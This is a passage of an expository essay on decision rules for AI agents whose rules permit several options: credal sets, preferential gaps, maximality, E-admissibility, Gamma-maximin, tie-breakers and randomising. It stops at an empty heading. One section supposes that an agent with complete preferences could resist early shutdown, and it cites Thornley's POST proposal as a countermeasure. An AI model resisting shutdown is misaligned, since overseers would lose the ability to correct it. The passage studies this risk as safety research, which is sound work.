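# What an AI agent should do when its decision rule permits several options

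## Exact ties, incomparable options and the step from a rule to a choice

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know how its options will turn out. The standard rule tells the agent to maximise expected utility. The agent gives each way the world could be a probability, and gives each outcome a number, its utility, for how good that outcome is. An option's expected utility is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by probability:

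E(f) = Σ p(ω) f(ω)

Here ω is a possible state of the world, p(ω) is its probability, and f(ω) is the utility of option f in that state. If one unit of money is worth one unit of utility, a bet that pays 10 when a fair coin lands heads and nothing when it lands tails has an expected utility of 5. The agent takes whichever option has the highest expected utility.

An agent that has all these numbers will nearly always find a single best option. Many agents lack them, and a sensible rule may then permit several options. Consider an AI assistant that looks after a client's server. Its job is to apply one of two settings, A or B. It can also leave the server alone (call this C), and it may be able to ask the client. A works better under one plausible pattern of traffic and B under another, and the assistant has too little data to predict which will occur. The client is the assistant's *principal*,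 the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts and who may correct it. C is the *status quo*, the option that results if the agent makes no change.

### Why an agent may be unable to rank its options

Suppose an agent has watched a hundred tosses of one coin, about half of them heads, and knows nothing about a second coin. A single probability distribution will probably give heads one half in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) sets out the case for a richer model, which represents the agent's beliefs with a set of probability distributions, called a *credal set*. The set gives heads only the probability 0.5 for the familiar coin, but may include every value from 0 to 1 for the unknown one. The entry compares such a set to a committee whose members each have one precise opinion. An option then has a range of expected utilities,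 and the members may disagree about which option is best.

Some human choices make more sense on this model. In Daniel Ellsberg's problem of 1961, an urn contains ninety marbles, thirty of them red and the rest blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would sooner bet on red than on blue, and would also sooner bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single distribution fits both choices: preferring the bet on red requires red to be more probable than blue, and preferring the bet on "not red" requires the reverse. (The pattern is far from universal, and some experiments suggest that it is rarer than people used to think.)

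Defenders of single distributions respond that the agent should assign one half to both coins, and that the difference lies in how it learns. One more toss barely changes its opinion of the coin it has watched but changes its opinion of the other coin a good deal. This captures a difference in the evidence, but it gives no reason to prefer a bet on the familiar coin, since both bets still have the same expected utility. The dispute matters because an agent with one distribution and one complete scale of utilities can face ties, but only ones that the slightest improvement to either option would break.

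Credal sets are now also used in machine learning. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) build one for each new case from similar training examples. Their method starts from every distribution within a certain distance of the best local estimate. That distance shrinks as similar examples accumulate, so unfamiliar cases get a wide set. Getting from the set to a single decision takes a further rule, and Löhr and colleagues use a worst-case rule, a version of Gamma-maximin.

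Preferences can be incomplete even where beliefs are complete. A client may care about both speed and privacy but have no view on how much of one to give up for the other. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that someone who delegates decisions to a language model cannot state a preference in advance for every choice that will come up.

The usual way of collecting preferences makes these gaps hard to see. Developers show people two answers from a model and have them pick the better one, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person in this position will appear irrational in the data the machine learns from. Someone who has to choose between incomparable options may pick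 at random, and so may choose differently when the same pair comes up again. They propose dropping the assumption that the person's preferences are complete.

### The small-improvement test

An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. In an *exact tie*, it values them equally, so any small improvement to one makes the agent prefer that one. In a *preferential gap*, the agent still has no preference after at least some improvements to one option. The test is to improve one option slightly and see whether the agent then prefers it.

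A trivial saving in disk space with B is reason enough to choose B if A and B are two names for the same server setting, but it probably won't help the assistant decide if each suits a different pattern of traffic.

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of someone who finds a career as a lawyer neither better nor worse than one as a clarinettist. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but the person may still find it neither better nor worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the same argument about preferences to the 1950s, when R. Duncan Luce published a version and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

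Elliott Thornley's example is ice cream. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley imagines someone with no preference between pistachio and mint, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, who nevertheless prefers the mint with chips to plain mint. Call pistachio X, mint Y and the improved mint Y+. The trio is ordinary enough, and yet no assignment of one utility number to each flavour can represent it, if a higher number is to mean a preference:

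1. No preference between X and Y means u(X) = u(Y).
2. No preference between X and Y+ means u(X) = u(Y+).
3. It follows that u(Y) = u(Y+).
4. But a preference for Y+ over Y means u(Y+) > u(Y), which contradicts line 3.

Thornley concludes that the representation is too limited, not that the trio is incoherent, and a small calculation supports this. Let X be a bet that pays 1 on heads, Y a bet that pays 1 on tails, and Y+ a bet that pays 1.1 on tails. Suppose the agent thinks the probability of heads is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and prefers one bet to another only when it has the higher expected utility under every distribution in that credal set.

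| Bet | Heads 0.3 | Heads 0.5 | Heads 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: 1 on heads | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Y: 1 on tails | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Y+: 1.1 on tails | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.33 |

Y+ beats Y in every column. X loses to both at one end of the range and beats both at the other, so the agent has no preference between X and either of them. An agent that knew the coin was fair would use only the middle column, where X and Y tie exactly, and would choose Y+ for its extra 0.1.

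The calculation also shows how large the gap is. Once the prize on tails rises above about 2.33, the bet on tails is better even if heads has probability 0.7, so the gap closes. If the credal set ran from 0 to 1, no prize on tails would be large enough, because the set would include a probability of 1 for heads. Thornley similarly distinguishes *local* gaps, which a big enough change (such as adding raisins to the mint) closes, from *global* gaps, which no change closes.

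Not everyone accepts that real options are ever incomparable. John Broome holds that words like "better" are merely vague, so it is indeterminate which of the two careers is better. Other philosophers think that one is better or that they are equal, and that we just don't know which. Ruth Chang accepts the cases but says the options are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. On all these views, an agent that has to act cannot identify a better option, and slightly improving one option does not help. The views differ on what might help later. If the problem is ignorance, more information could resolve it, so asking the client looks more worthwhile than it would if the client had no answer to give.

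### From permitted options to an action

A decision rule takes a set of options and returns those it does not rule out, called the *permitted options* or the choice set. Suppose the options are X, Y and Y+, where Y+ is better than Y, and neither X nor Y+ is at least as good as the other. A reasonable rule excludes Y and returns X and Y+. A stricter rule, which permits only an option at least as good as every alternative, returns nothing. The economist Amartya Sen's weaker requirement, that the chosen option be no worse than any alternative, permits both X and Y+. Maximality, which the forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* describes as a natural extension of expected value to credal sets, works like Sen's requirement.

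A decision rule may permit several configurations for a server, but the agent can apply only one. The agent's *tie-breaker* is whatever selects one action from the permitted options. Any agent that acts in such a case has a tie-breaker, even if it is a poor one or one its designers never thought about.

Programmers often use a function called argmax to pick the option with the highest score. According to the documentation of NumPy, a standard Python library for numerical work, argmax returns the position of the first maximum when several scores tie. So if the assistant's code uses argmax and gives A and B equal scores, the client gets whichever setting a programmer happened to list first.

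A language model's tie-breaker is partly chance. The model gives every possible next word or word fragment a score, and the software then draws one at random, with odds that depend on the scores. Between two answers A and B with scores u(A) and u(B), the odds are

P(A) / P(B) = exp((u(A) − u(B)) / τ)

where τ, the temperature, sets how much randomness to allow. Equal scores give a coin flip. As τ approaches zero, the higher score wins however small its lead. Buchanan and Foster found that changing an option's place in a menu can change the value that a model attaches to it, and that an extra option worse than both of the others can shift how strongly it favours one of them. The order of preference stayed fairly stable all the same, so these effects altered actual choices only near indifference. That is where tie-breakers do their work.

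List order can matter a lot in such cases. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) had language models choose between two matched products and varied which one came first. GPT-4o, now an old model, took the first product in 56.3% of trials overall, and in about 65% where the product descriptions gave little basis for choosing. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, took the first in about 97%. Such a bias can be mistaken for indifference between the products. If each product comes first half the time, a model that always takes the first will choose each product half the time. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports a far stronger preference for early positions among humans than among most of the language models it tested.

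When someone's known preferences don't settle a choice, a model sometimes applies a rule of its own without saying so. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles that person would prefer. When neither bundle was at least as good as the other item for item, the ranking did not determine the answer. In these cases, all four models nearly always chose the bundle with the better top item, even when it held one item and the other held twenty, and they seldom flagged this as an assumption. Across the study's wider set of unanswerable questions, the models did better on some tasks when the prompt offered "not enough information" as an answer.

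How much this matters depends on the kind of tie. When two settings are exactly equal, list order is as good a tie-breaker as any, at least if nobody with an interest in the result controls it. When there is a preferential gap between the options, they differ in ways the principal may care about, so the order in which they happened to be typed is a strange way to decide.

### Shutdown, correction and four ways to finish

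A principal may want to switch an agent off. An agent is *shutdownable* if it shuts down when told to and neither prevents nor causes that instruction. *Corrigibility* also covers accepting modification and repairing safety measures, and on the usual definition a corrigible agent must keep doing these things even as it changes itself or builds other agents.

The difference between ties and gaps matters for shutdown because an agent may have preferences about when its own run ends. Thornley worries about agents with complete preferences. Such an agent can lack a preference between an early and a late shutdown only if the two are exactly tied, and any small improvement to the longer run would then give it a reason to resist early shutdown. A preferential gap can survive such improvements, so Thornley proposes training agents to have gaps between all runs of different length, a condition called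 POST. Gaps may also have a drawback, since an agent that prefers Y+ to Y but has no preference between X and either one can, if careless, make a series of trades that leaves it worse off than when it started.

Benavoli and colleagues use a game in which a robot can act at once, defer to a human, or do nothing. If an agent with several permitted options acts at once, it must still pick one. The assistant with the server therefore has four ways to proceed. It can choose between A and B at random or use a second rule, such as taking the setting that is easier to undo. It can also do nothing and stay with C, or ask the client to choose between A and B.

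## What maximality, E-admissibility and Gamma-maximin permit

The decision rule determines how many options are left for a tie-breaker to choose between. Maximality, E-admissibility and Gamma-maximin all use a credal set, and they reduce to maximising expected utility when that set contains a single distribution. When it contains more than one, the three rules can give three different answers, even to a small problem.

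*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) uses a problem that fits the server assistant with little change. Let E be the event that traffic follows the pattern that suits setting A. The assistant's data show only that the probability of E is between 0.25 and 0.75. Setting A is worth 1 if E occurs and 0 otherwise, and setting B is worth 1 if E does not occur and 0 otherwise. Option C, leaving the server alone, is worth 0.4 either way.

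| Option | P(E) = 0.25 | P(E) = 0.5 | P(E) = 0.75 | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

An option's *lower expectation* is its lowest expected utility across the distributions in the credal set. K is the credal set, and E_p(f) is the expected utility of option f under distribution p.

### Maximality

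Maximality permits an option unless some single alternative beats it across the whole credal set:

maximality permits f ⇔ there is no g such that E_p(g) > E_p(f) for every p in K

A is worth more than C only when P(E) is above 0.4, B is worth more than C only when P(E) is below 0.6, and A is worth more than B only when P(E) is above 0.5. No option beats another across the whole range of P(E), so maximality permits all three.

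The rule applies Sen's requirement to credal sets. Peter Walley named it maximality in his 1991 theory of imprecise probabilities. For Walley, g beats f if the lower expectation of g − f is above zero, which means that the agent would pay some positive price to swap f for g. Bradley (2015), in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, defends the rule by comparing the credal set to a committee. If every member ranks g above f, the agent should not choose f. If the members disagree, neither option rules out the other.

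### E-admissibility

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter test in 1974. An option has to be best, or level with the best, under at least one distribution:

E-admissibility permits f ⇔ there is a p in K such that E_p(f) ≥ E_p(g) for every g

A passes because it is best when P(E) is at least 0.5, and B passes because it is best when P(E) is at most 0.5. C fails because it is worth only 0.4, while the better of A and B is worth at least 0.5 whatever the probability of E.

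On the committee picture, each member names a favourite and the agent may take any option that someone named. This is attractive because the agent's choice is always best according to at least one complete set of opinions that its evidence allows. No probability of E, inside the range or outside it, would make C the best choice, so no member would name it.

The blog post *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities* notes that the definitions of maximality and E-admissibility differ only in the order of their quantifiers. Maximality rejects an option f if a single alternative is better under every distribution, while E-admissibility rejects f if every distribution makes some alternative better, even if the alternative varies. C loses to B when E is improbable and to A when E is probable, so E-admissibility rejects it. Maximality permits C because it compares options two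 at a time, and neither A nor B is better than C under every distribution.

### Gamma-maximin

Gamma-maximin picks the option with the highest lower expectation:

choose the f that maximises min E_p(f), taking the minimum over all p in K

Γ is a common symbol in statistics for a set of distributions. In the example, Γ-maximin picks C, whose lower expectation is 0.4, against 0.25 for A and B. If the agent is completely ignorant, so that K contains every distribution, an option's lower expectation is the value of its worst possible outcome. The rule then becomes maximin, an older rule that the statistician Abraham Wald made famous. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the version with a credal set its standard foundation in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1989).

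The case for Gamma-maximin is that it guarantees a minimum expected utility. C has an expected utility of at least 0.4 under every distribution in the credal set, and neither of the other options guarantees more than 0.25.

The value of C determines how far the rules disagree.

| Value of C | Maximality permits | E-admissibility permits | Gamma-maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | A, B | A, B | A or B (exact tie) |
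| Between 0.25 and 0.5 | A, B, C | A, B | C |
| Between 0.5 and 0.75 | A, B, C | A, B, C | C |
| Above 0.75 | C | C | C |

### How the permitted sets overlap

Every E-admissible option is also maximal, and so is every option that Gamma-maximin picks. Troffaes (2007) proves both inclusions in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*. If f is best under some distribution p, then no alternative beats f under p, so none beats it under every distribution. Now suppose Gamma-maximin picks f. If some g beat f under every distribution, it would beat f even under the distribution where g does worst. Since f is worth at least its lower expectation there, g would have the higher lower expectation, and Gamma-maximin would not have picked f.

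The argument for Gamma-maximin holds only if the credal set includes its end points. Schervish and colleagues change the range in their example to "more than 0.4 and at most 0.75". A then beats C under every distribution, but the worst case for A comes arbitrarily close to 0.4, so Gamma-maximin ranks the two equally.

Neither E-admissibility nor Gamma-maximin always permits every option that the other permits. With C at 0.4, they have no permitted option in common. They also disagree in a larger example from Troffaes, which has six bets on a coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7.

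| Bet | Heads | Tails | Range of expected utility | Rules that permit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | Maximality, E-admissibility |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | Maximality, E-admissibility |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | Maximality, E-admissibility |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Maximality, Gamma-maximin |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | None |

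Bet 1 is worth slightly more than bet 6 under every distribution in the range, although bet 6 can be worth a good deal. Like C, bet 5 is never best, because bet 3 beats it when the chance of heads is above 0.35 and bet 2 beats it when the chance is below about 0.41, but no single bet beats it across the whole range.

Maximality and E-admissibility agree when there are only two options, because an option that its rival doesn't beat under every distribution in the credal set must be at least as good as that rival under at least one. De Bock (2020) proves in *Archimedean Choice Functions* that they agree on every finite menu only if the credal set contains a single distribution.

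The rules also respond differently to new evidence. Troffaes points out that when the credal set shrinks, maximality and E-admissibility never permit an option they had previously ruled out, but Gamma-maximin may. Suppose the assistant collects more data and raises the lower end of its range for P(E) from 0.25 to 0.45. A is now worth at least 0.45, so maximality rules out C and still permits A and B. Gamma-maximin also rules out C, but it now selects A, which it had previously ruled out.

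### What a coin flip changes

Suppose the assistant can also toss a fair coin, applying A on heads and B on tails. Call this option D. Provided the coin has nothing to do with the traffic, the expected utility of D is

0.5 × P(E) + 0.5 × (1 − P(E)) = 0.5

whatever P(E) is. D therefore beats C by 0.1 under every distribution. Maximality now rejects C and permits A, B and D. E-admissibility permits the same three, because D is level with A and B when P(E) is 0.5. Gamma-maximin switches from C to D, whose lower expectation of 0.5 is the highest available. The coin doesn't have to be fair to defeat C. Any device that selects A with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 will do, though only a fair one guarantees as much as 0.5.

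This is a case of a general result of Walley's. If an agent can mix its options in any proportions, and its credal set is convex and includes its boundary, maximality and E-admissibility permit exactly the same options. Schervish and colleagues also prove this result and show that the condition on the boundary matters. In one of their examples, there are three possible states and the credal set is missing part of its boundary. Maximality then permits an option that is not best under any distribution in the set, even though every mixture is available.

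Troffaes treats mixtures as a point in favour of E-admissibility. Taking bet 2 with probability 0.2 and bet 3 with probability 0.8 has an expected payoff of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, while bet 5 pays only 2.35, so perhaps bet 5 should not count as acceptable. Bradley disagrees, because it's hard to see why a mixture that isn't available should count against an option that is.

For a software agent, the two rules usually agree in practice, because they agree whenever the mixture is available and programs can nearly always generate a random number. They differ when the principal forbids leaving the matter to chance, or when a random choice has drawbacks that the figure of 0.5 leaves out. For example, a client might object to having a server configured by coin toss. Also, once the coin has landed, the agent holds plain A or plain B, each with a lower expectation of 0.25, and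 under Gamma-maximin it would then prefer C.

### Exact ties, gaps and the meaning of "permitted"

Gamma-maximin ranks options by a single number, so two options tie only if their numbers are equal. Without C and the coin, A and B tie at 0.25. If the prize for B then rises from 1 to 1.01, Gamma-maximin permits only B. Under maximality and E-admissibility, A remains permissible until the prize for B rises above 3. These two rules therefore leave preferential gaps, in which a small improvement to one option doesn't rule out the other. Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, call rules like Gamma-maximin "indecision-resistant" and rules like the other two "indecision-prone".

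Options that tie exactly under Gamma-maximin can still differ. A and B have the same lower expectation but pay out in opposite circumstances, so the client may well care which one the assistant applies, even though adding a tiny bonus to either would break the tie.

The value of an answer depends on what the agent would do with it and without it, and maximality and E-admissibility can leave that choice open. According to *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), these two rules need an extra convention for selecting an option before they yield a single value for information, while Gamma-maximin does not. An assistant that uses maximality or E-admissibility therefore needs such a convention to calculate whether asking the client a question is worth the delay.

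Accounts differ on how strongly a rule endorses the options it permits. De Bock describes two readings. On the first, the rule has chosen every option in the set. On the second, it has only rejected the rest, and the agent can't tell which of the remaining options to choose. De Bock leans towards the second, weaker reading. So does Bradley, who compares the rule to a vegetarian crossing out every meat dish on a menu. The dishes left over need not be equally good. If the permitted options have only passed a test for one kind of flaw, a second test for breaking ties could still improve on picking at random.

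### What each rule gives up

Expected utility theory rests on several axioms. *Completeness* requires the agent to rank every pair of options. *Independence* requires the agent's preference between two options to stay the same when it mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with a third. Maximality and E-admissibility drop completeness, while Gamma-maximin keeps it and weakens independence.

Gilboa and Schmeidler replace independence with certainty-independence, which requires preferences to stay unchanged only when options are mixed with a constant payoff. They add uncertainty aversion, which says that a mixture of two equally ranked options is at least as good as either. In the coin flip, for example, A and B both rank at 0.25 and their mixture ranks at 0.5, which full independence would rule out. An agent that satisfies these conditions and the more familiar axioms behaves as if it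 maximised lower expectation over a convex credal set.

De Bock does something similar for the other two rules. The starting point is a group of background conditions that De Bock calls Archimedean. Part of the idea behind them is that if one option is better than another, it stays better after the agent pays some small enough price for it. Adding one further condition then singles out each rule:

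- *Binary choice* yields maximality. An option is acceptable on a menu exactly when it is acceptable against each alternative taken alone.
- *Mixing* yields E-admissibility. If some combination of gambles is better than the status quo, then at least one of the gambles in it must be better too.

In the server example, swapping C for A is a gamble, and so is swapping C for B. But combining half of each swap gains 0.1 for certain, so it is better than keeping C. Mixing then requires that A or B be better than C, which is enough to reject C even if the agent doesn't know which of them is better. Maximality, by contrast, rejects C only if the agent can name a better option.

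De Bock proves that an agent can satisfy both conditions only by maximising expected utility with a single distribution.

### Objections and replies

Maximality can permit a great deal. If P(E) could be anything from 0 to 1, maximality would let the assistant leave the server alone even if doing so were worth only 0.001, because A and B could each be worth nothing. Bradley's version of the problem uses a coin of completely unknown bias. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. The other pays £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads, plus a small sum, such as a penny, whatever happens. If the coin is fair, the bet on one toss is worth 50p and the bet on ten tosses is worth about 1.1p. The bet on ten is better only if the chance of heads is below about 1% or above about 99.9%, but maximality permits it because the chance could be in either range.

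E-admissibility also permits the bet on ten heads, because that bet is best when the chance of heads is exactly 0 or exactly 1. Gamma-maximin picks it, because the bet guarantees a penny rather than nothing. The trouble comes mostly from including such extreme chances in the credal set. Bradley replies that maximality gives only a necessary condition for a reasonable choice, and that with moderately imprecise beliefs it often rules out enough options to settle the choice. A rule that minimises the largest possible regret would exclude the bet on ten heads, but it breaks other consistency conditions that Bradley finds attractive.

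The usual complaint about Gamma-maximin is that a single distribution determines the choice. Suppose setting A were worth 1.5 when E occurs. Its expected value would exceed C's whenever P(E) is above about 0.27, which is nearly the whole range, and would reach 1.125 at the top of the range. Gamma-maximin would still choose C unless A were worth more than 1.6 when E occurs.

Whether that is a fault depends on what the principal wants. For some jobs a guarantee is worth some loss of average performance, and the loss can be small. Löhr and colleagues tested their worst-case rule in classification, with data unlike the training data, and in reinforcement learning, and found that it avoided catastrophic decisions while performing almost as well on average. Their rule modifies Gamma-maximin by concentrating on the worst share of losses under each distribution before taking the worst case over the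 credal set. Plain Gamma-maximin guards against having the wrong distribution, but does nothing extra about rare disasters whose probability the agent knows. An option that gains 1 with a known probability of 0.99 and loses 50 otherwise has an expected utility of 0.49, so all three rules would prefer it to C. That preference is right if the numbers accurately measure how bad the disaster is, but Löhr and colleagues don't rely on that.

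Bradley also objects that Gamma-maximin violates independence. Suppose that, with the same coin of unknown bias, bet c pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails, while bet d pays £2 on heads and £8 on tails. Gamma-maximin picks d, whose worst case is £2. Now suppose a fair die is also rolled. If it shows an odd number, the agent gets the bet it chose. If it shows an even number, the agent gets £6 on tails and nothing on heads, whichever bet it chose. The worst case is now an expected £3 for c and £1 for d, so Gamma-maximin picks c. The choice makes a difference only if the die shows an odd number, so it is hard to see why a prize for even numbers should reverse it.

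A defender can answer that the extra prize works as a hedge because it pays out on tails, when c pays nothing. Certainty-independence allows such hedging. The answer is reasonable if the agent evaluates the whole arrangement before the die is rolled, but less reasonable if it chooses after seeing an odd number.

E-admissibility can rule out a safe option. Bradley describes two bets on the coin of unknown bias. One gains £10 on heads and loses £5 on tails, and the other does the reverse. The agent can also decline to bet. E-admissibility permits declining when only one bet is on offer, but not when both are. Likewise, the server assistant may leave the server alone if A is the only setting available, but not if it can also apply B. Bradley considers this a defect, arguing that an option acceptable against each rival should be acceptable against both.

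There is a good case for rejecting C. When A is the only alternative, C is best if P(E) is below 0.4. Once B is available, C isn't best at any probability, so the agent no longer has that reason to choose it. E-admissibility can still permit safe options. It would permit C if C were worth 0.5, and in an example of Kikuti and colleagues with five actions and three states, a certain payoff of 5 is both E-admissible and the Gamma-maximin choice. But the rejection depends on C's value being correct. If 0.4 leaves out how much the client dislikes unrequested changes, E-admissibility wrongly rejects C. Levi's second step, which ranks options by how secure they are, can't restore C because it applies only to E-admissible options.

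Another objection to all three rules is that an agent following one of them may not choose that same rule for its future decisions. *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities* tests this with an agent that gives one of two states a probability between 0.3 and 0.4. The agent will face a choice among three options with whole-number payoffs, with every such problem equally likely, and it picks at random whenever its rule permits several options. Each of the three rules favours maximising expected utility with a probability of 0.35 over using itself. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek find a related problem for decision theories that accommodate attitudes to risk. Under some kinds of uncertainty about future decisions, these theories forbid the strategy they recommend.

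This is awkward, but the test assumes that the agent knows exactly how likely each decision problem is. An agent with imprecise beliefs about the world may be just as unsure which choices it will face. Picking at random may also cause some of the loss under maximality and E-admissibility, and if so, a better tie-breaker would reduce it. But random picking can hardly be the whole explanation, since Gamma-maximin leaves fewer options to pick from and also fails the test.

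### The cost of computing the rules

These rules are simple enough to run on real systems. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) lists all three as ways to turn an AI classifier's credal set into a decision, with labels as the options. When linear constraints describe the credal set, finding a lower expectation is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The computing time then depends mainly on how many of these programs each rule needs.

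Gamma-maximin requires solving one linear program per option, as *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and interval dominance* (2021) sets out. Maximality may require one for every ordered pair of options, so a hundred options could take 9,900 programs. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (2019) describes a method that stops comparing an option as soon as another option beats it. With this method, a hundred options take 198 programs if the first one examined is the only maximal one.

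Kikuti and colleagues show that checking E-admissibility takes only one program per option, although earlier writers treated it as harder because it involves all the options at once. The program checks whether any distribution in the credal set makes that option at least as good as every rival, with one constraint per rival. Troffaes recommends a quick filter before applying either maximality or E-admissibility, which discards any option whose highest expected utility is below another's lowest. In the example with six bets, this removes bet 4, which is worth at most 2.30, because bet 5 is worth 2.35 for certain.

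Computing time is a poor reason to prefer one rule to another when the agent faces a single choice among a modest number of options. A series of choices can be much harder, because the agent may have to multiply uncertain probabilities along each branch of a decision tree, and the optimization problems it must solve are then not always linear.

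## Settling the choice alone, by chance or by a second rule

In the server example, E-admissibility leaves the assistant with A and B, and maximality leaves it with C as well. One view is that any permitted option will do, so the assistant should take one and proceed. A rival view is that it should first apply a further test to the remaining options. On both views, the assistant chooses without asking the client.

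### Picking and choosing

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing in *Picking and Choosing* (1977). They say a person chooses when taking one of several alternatives is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them" (quoted in Sunstein, *Picking vs. Choosing*), and picks when the preferences are symmetrical. A shopper facing a shelf of identical tins of soup has a reason to take a tin but no reason to take one tin over another, so the shopper picks one. An agent that could choose but not pick would be stuck, like Buridan's donkey, which starves between two equal bales of hay.

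Finding a reason to prefer one option may take more effort than it is worth, even if Leibniz was right that such cases never arise because the options always differ in some way that enough reflection will find. Someone who needs a hotel room for one night can reasonably book one of several decent hotels without comparing them in detail. Sunstein adds that picking is easier than choosing, and that it sometimes makes sense even for government officials.

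The argument about the tins only partly carries over to settings A and B, because the tins are exactly tied, while the settings are separated by a preferential gap. The shopper would rather have any tin than none, and the assistant similarly does better to toss a coin between A and B than to leave the server alone. But the choice of setting may make a large difference to the client, whereas it doesn't matter which tin the shopper gets. A closer comparison is with someone who must open one of two doors, with a prize behind one and a disaster behind the other, and has no clue which is which. It is reasonable to pick a door even though the outcomes differ so much, because nothing the person knows favours either.

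### A fixed pick or a random one

Stone's *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (2014) lists four ways to proceed when reasons don't single out an option: picking, randomizing, deferring and judging. Picking and randomizing are quite different for software, though people often conflate them.

Suppose the assistant always takes the setting whose name comes first in the alphabet. This rule is arbitrary but fixed, so the same options always lead to the same choice. An assistant that randomises leaves the choice to something it doesn't control, such as a coin toss.

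A fixed pick is easy to audit. Anyone who knows the convention and the permitted settings can work out which one the assistant should have applied, and a mismatch points to a bug or tampering. But people can also exploit a predictable pick. A vendor who learned about the alphabetical convention would have a good reason to choose a product name that comes early in the alphabet.

A random pick gives the vendor nothing to exploit, but it is harder to check. An auditor who sees only that the assistant applied B can't distinguish an honest toss from one that the assistant repeated until B came up. The usual remedy is a pseudorandom generator, which computes a random-looking sequence from a starting number called a seed. If the client sets the seed and keeps it from outsiders, the client can recompute every pick and the vendor can't predict any of them. How good the randomness must be depends on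 the task. Icard (2019) points out in *Why Be Random?* that the second hand of a clock is random enough for some tasks, whereas cryptography needs methods that practically no computer could predict.

An arbitrary pick can look like a preference afterwards. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, an essay on agents with preferential gaps, describes a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. The mule picks arbitrarily, but once it starts walking, its destination is predictable. An observer who saw only the walk to the hay might conclude that the mule prefers hay. A reader of the server's logs could make the same mistake, so the assistant should record every permitted option as well as the one it took.

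A fixed pick also makes identical cases succeed or fail together. Suppose a hundred servers face the same traffic pattern. If the assistant applies A to all of them, either all hundred get the right setting or none does, and the same is true if it tosses one coin to choose a setting for all of them. Giving A to fifty servers and B to the other fifty guarantees exactly fifty successes. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) distinguishes such diversification from the random choice of a single action, and finds that the value of mixing depends on the decision criterion. Under gamma-maximin, the even split is better here, whereas an agent that was sure P(E) was 0.6 would apply A to every server.

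### When chance has a use of its own

On the standard theory, a coin never improves a decision. If the agent takes option a with probability δ(a), its expected utility is

Σ δ(a) E(a)

which is an average of the options' expected utilities, and an average can't be higher than the highest number in it. Icard states the condition more generally. Randomising can be strictly better only if the agent values some mixture above the weighted average of its ingredients. Lower expectation does this, which is why the fair coin scored higher than either A or B. An agent that uses Gamma-maximin might therefore pay for a coin, while one that maximises expected utility with a single distribution would not.

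Icard finds two reasons why even an expected utility maximiser might randomise, both of which come from limited resources. One is that it may run out of time to think. A footballer about to take a penalty can't reliably predict which way the goalkeeper will dive, but kicking left or right at random gives an even chance of going the other way. If that is the best plan the kicker has found when the whistle blows, the kicker should use it, even though more thought might have produced a better plan that isn't random.

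Memory is the other limit. Icard imagines a driver who will pass 35 stop signs, with a 10% chance that a police officer is waiting at each. A ticket costs 20 units. Stopping K times costs 1.1^K, because the wear on the car compounds. The costs of the available policies are as follows.

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Stop at 32 signs and skip 3 | 27.1 |
| Skip each sign with probability 0.1 | 27.4 |
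| Stop at every sign | 28.1 |
| Skip every sign | 71.0 |

The best policy requires the driver to keep count. A driver with no memory does best by skipping signs at random.

The gain can be much larger. In another of Icard's examples, an agent has to work out whether a coin lands heads 99% or 90% of the time, and it can remember only its current guess. Without randomness, the best design starts with 99%, switches to 90% at the first tails and stays there. After 500 tosses it is barely better than chance. If the agent instead returns to 99% with a probability of about 0.03 after each later heads, it is right at least 77% of the time.

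An assistant that handles each client in a separate session, with no record of the others, is in the same position as the forgetful driver. To spread A and B over many servers, it has to choose between them at random each time. It would not need to do this if the sessions shared a log.

### Tossing a new coin every time

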